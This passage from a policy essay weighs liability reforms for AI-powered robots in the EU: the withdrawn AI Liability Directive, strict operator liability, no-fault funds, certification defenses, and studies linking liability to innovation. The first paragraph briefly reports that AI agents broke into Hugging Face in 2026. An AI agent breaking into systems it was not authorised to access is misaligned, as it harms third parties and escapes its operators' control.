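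Her request for rules on testing and development, which Stanciuc reports, has a stronger basis. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies can't claim compensation under the product directive, and a maker has a defense if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, tells Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some lawmakers see a gap here. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, says fines under that act punish companies but don't compensate victims.

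The center-right Swedish lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. A better argument for waiting is that the product directive is only now starting to apply, so nobody knows yet which deserving claims will fail. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the AI Liability Directive "premature and unnecessary" and complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical cases. The committee also feared that outside investors would fund lawsuits that small companies could not afford to fight. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that in an earlier debate, a Liberal lawmaker said critics of the proposal knew of no case that existing law didn't cover.

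The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial answer to the Liberal lawmaker. National negligence law probably covers it, but a victim may find it very hard to prove what a developer did wrong inside its own laboratory, which is the problem the withdrawn directive was designed to address.

The center-right is divided over the withdrawal. Voss criticized it for leaving "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that the two wrote to the Commission asking for an updated version. But the proposal would have reduced the fragmentation only in part, by harmonizing some rules on evidence. Each country would still have defined fault and decided which losses to compensate.

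### Strict liability for operators

Another reform would make the fleet operator pay even if it did nothing wrong. The European Parliament recommended this for high-risk AI in October 2020, according to The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*. Parliament's text would have required insurance and capped liability for death or injury at €2 million. A 2025 study for Parliament by the law professor Andrea Bertolini found the product directive inadequate for high-risk systems and also proposed strict liability for them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

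The best argument for this reform is its simplicity. The cyclist can find out who runs the robots and doesn't have to prove a defect. The operator also decides how many robots are on the street and can keep them in the depot when it rains. But it can't retrain the base model. The companies that can retrain it will bear the full cost of their mistakes only if the operator recovers its money from them, which is difficult.

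Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with a similar problem for self-driving vehicles. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever else was responsible. The insurer, which has engineers, lawyers and many similar cases, therefore takes on the difficult argument about causes. If it has 500 claims against the same sensor company, it can pay for an experiment that would cost too much to run for a single claim.

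### A no-fault fund

A no-fault fund would pay anyone injured by a robot, whether or not a defect or carelessness caused the injury. New Zealand has compensated most accidental injuries this way since 1974 and largely bars lawsuits over them. Such a fund is attractive for learned systems because a cyclist injured by a robot could receive money within weeks, even if nobody ever worked out why the robot swerved.

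A fund that charges every maker the same amount weakens the incentive to fix defects. With 10 injuries a year among 10,000 robots, a fund paying €160,000 per injury needs €160 per robot. Suppose ten equally large makers contribute, and one of them could halve its injuries by spending €50 per robot. Under ordinary liability, it would save €80 per robot in compensation. Under the fund, every maker's contribution would fall by only €8 per robot, so the maker has no financial reason to make the repair. The fund could charge each maker according to its own record, but it would then have to decide which company in the chain caused each accident.

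Evidence from American car insurance is mixed. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001), linked no-fault insurance to more fatal accidents. David Loughran's study for RAND in the same year found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies looked at human drivers, who can be hurt in a crash themselves. A robot maker isn't in physical danger when the cyclist is, so its financial incentives probably matter more.

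### A defense for makers that followed the rules

Some reformers would go further than the directive and protect any maker that met recognized safety standards. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have given AI developers certified by an approved private body a defense against injury claims.

Such a defense would reward companies for investing in safety before an accident, and protect careful makers from having to pay just because a court later preferred a different design. But it depends on demanding standards, and the standards for AI are still incomplete. Also, if all the companies had certificates, the cyclist and her health insurer would bear the whole €200,000. A fund for people injured by certified products would make the proposal much fairer.

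### Evidence on safety and innovation

Supporters of liability expect it to make products safer, and opponents expect it to discourage new ones. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that both can happen. Among American manufacturers, higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high.

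*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studies a case much like the robot's supply chain. Around 1990, lawsuits over jaw and breast implants greatly increased the risk for companies that supplied plastics to implant makers. Large suppliers withdrew from a market that earned them little. Patents for implants then fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of such materials from many of these lawsuits.

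A base model company that earns a few euros per robot could make the same choice. This is a good argument for letting suppliers limit their liability by contract, provided the robot maker can still pay the victim, but a weaker one for reducing what victims receive.

Limiting liability doesn't always help innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that American states that limited doctors' liability had fewer medical device patents afterwards. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer devices.

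The evidence on safety is weaker. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd found that several American reforms limiting liability were associated with fewer non-traffic accidental deaths, and one with more. They suggest that lower liability costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But states that changed their laws may have differed in other ways, and the study doesn't isolate product makers' decisions.

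None of this research concerns products whose makers can retrain them after an accident, and patents are a poor measure of whether a robot has become safer. The new EU directive will also be hard to study, because nearly every member state is supposed to start applying it on the same day. Austria's delay might provide a small comparison, but serious robot accidents are probably too rare for a few months' difference to show much.
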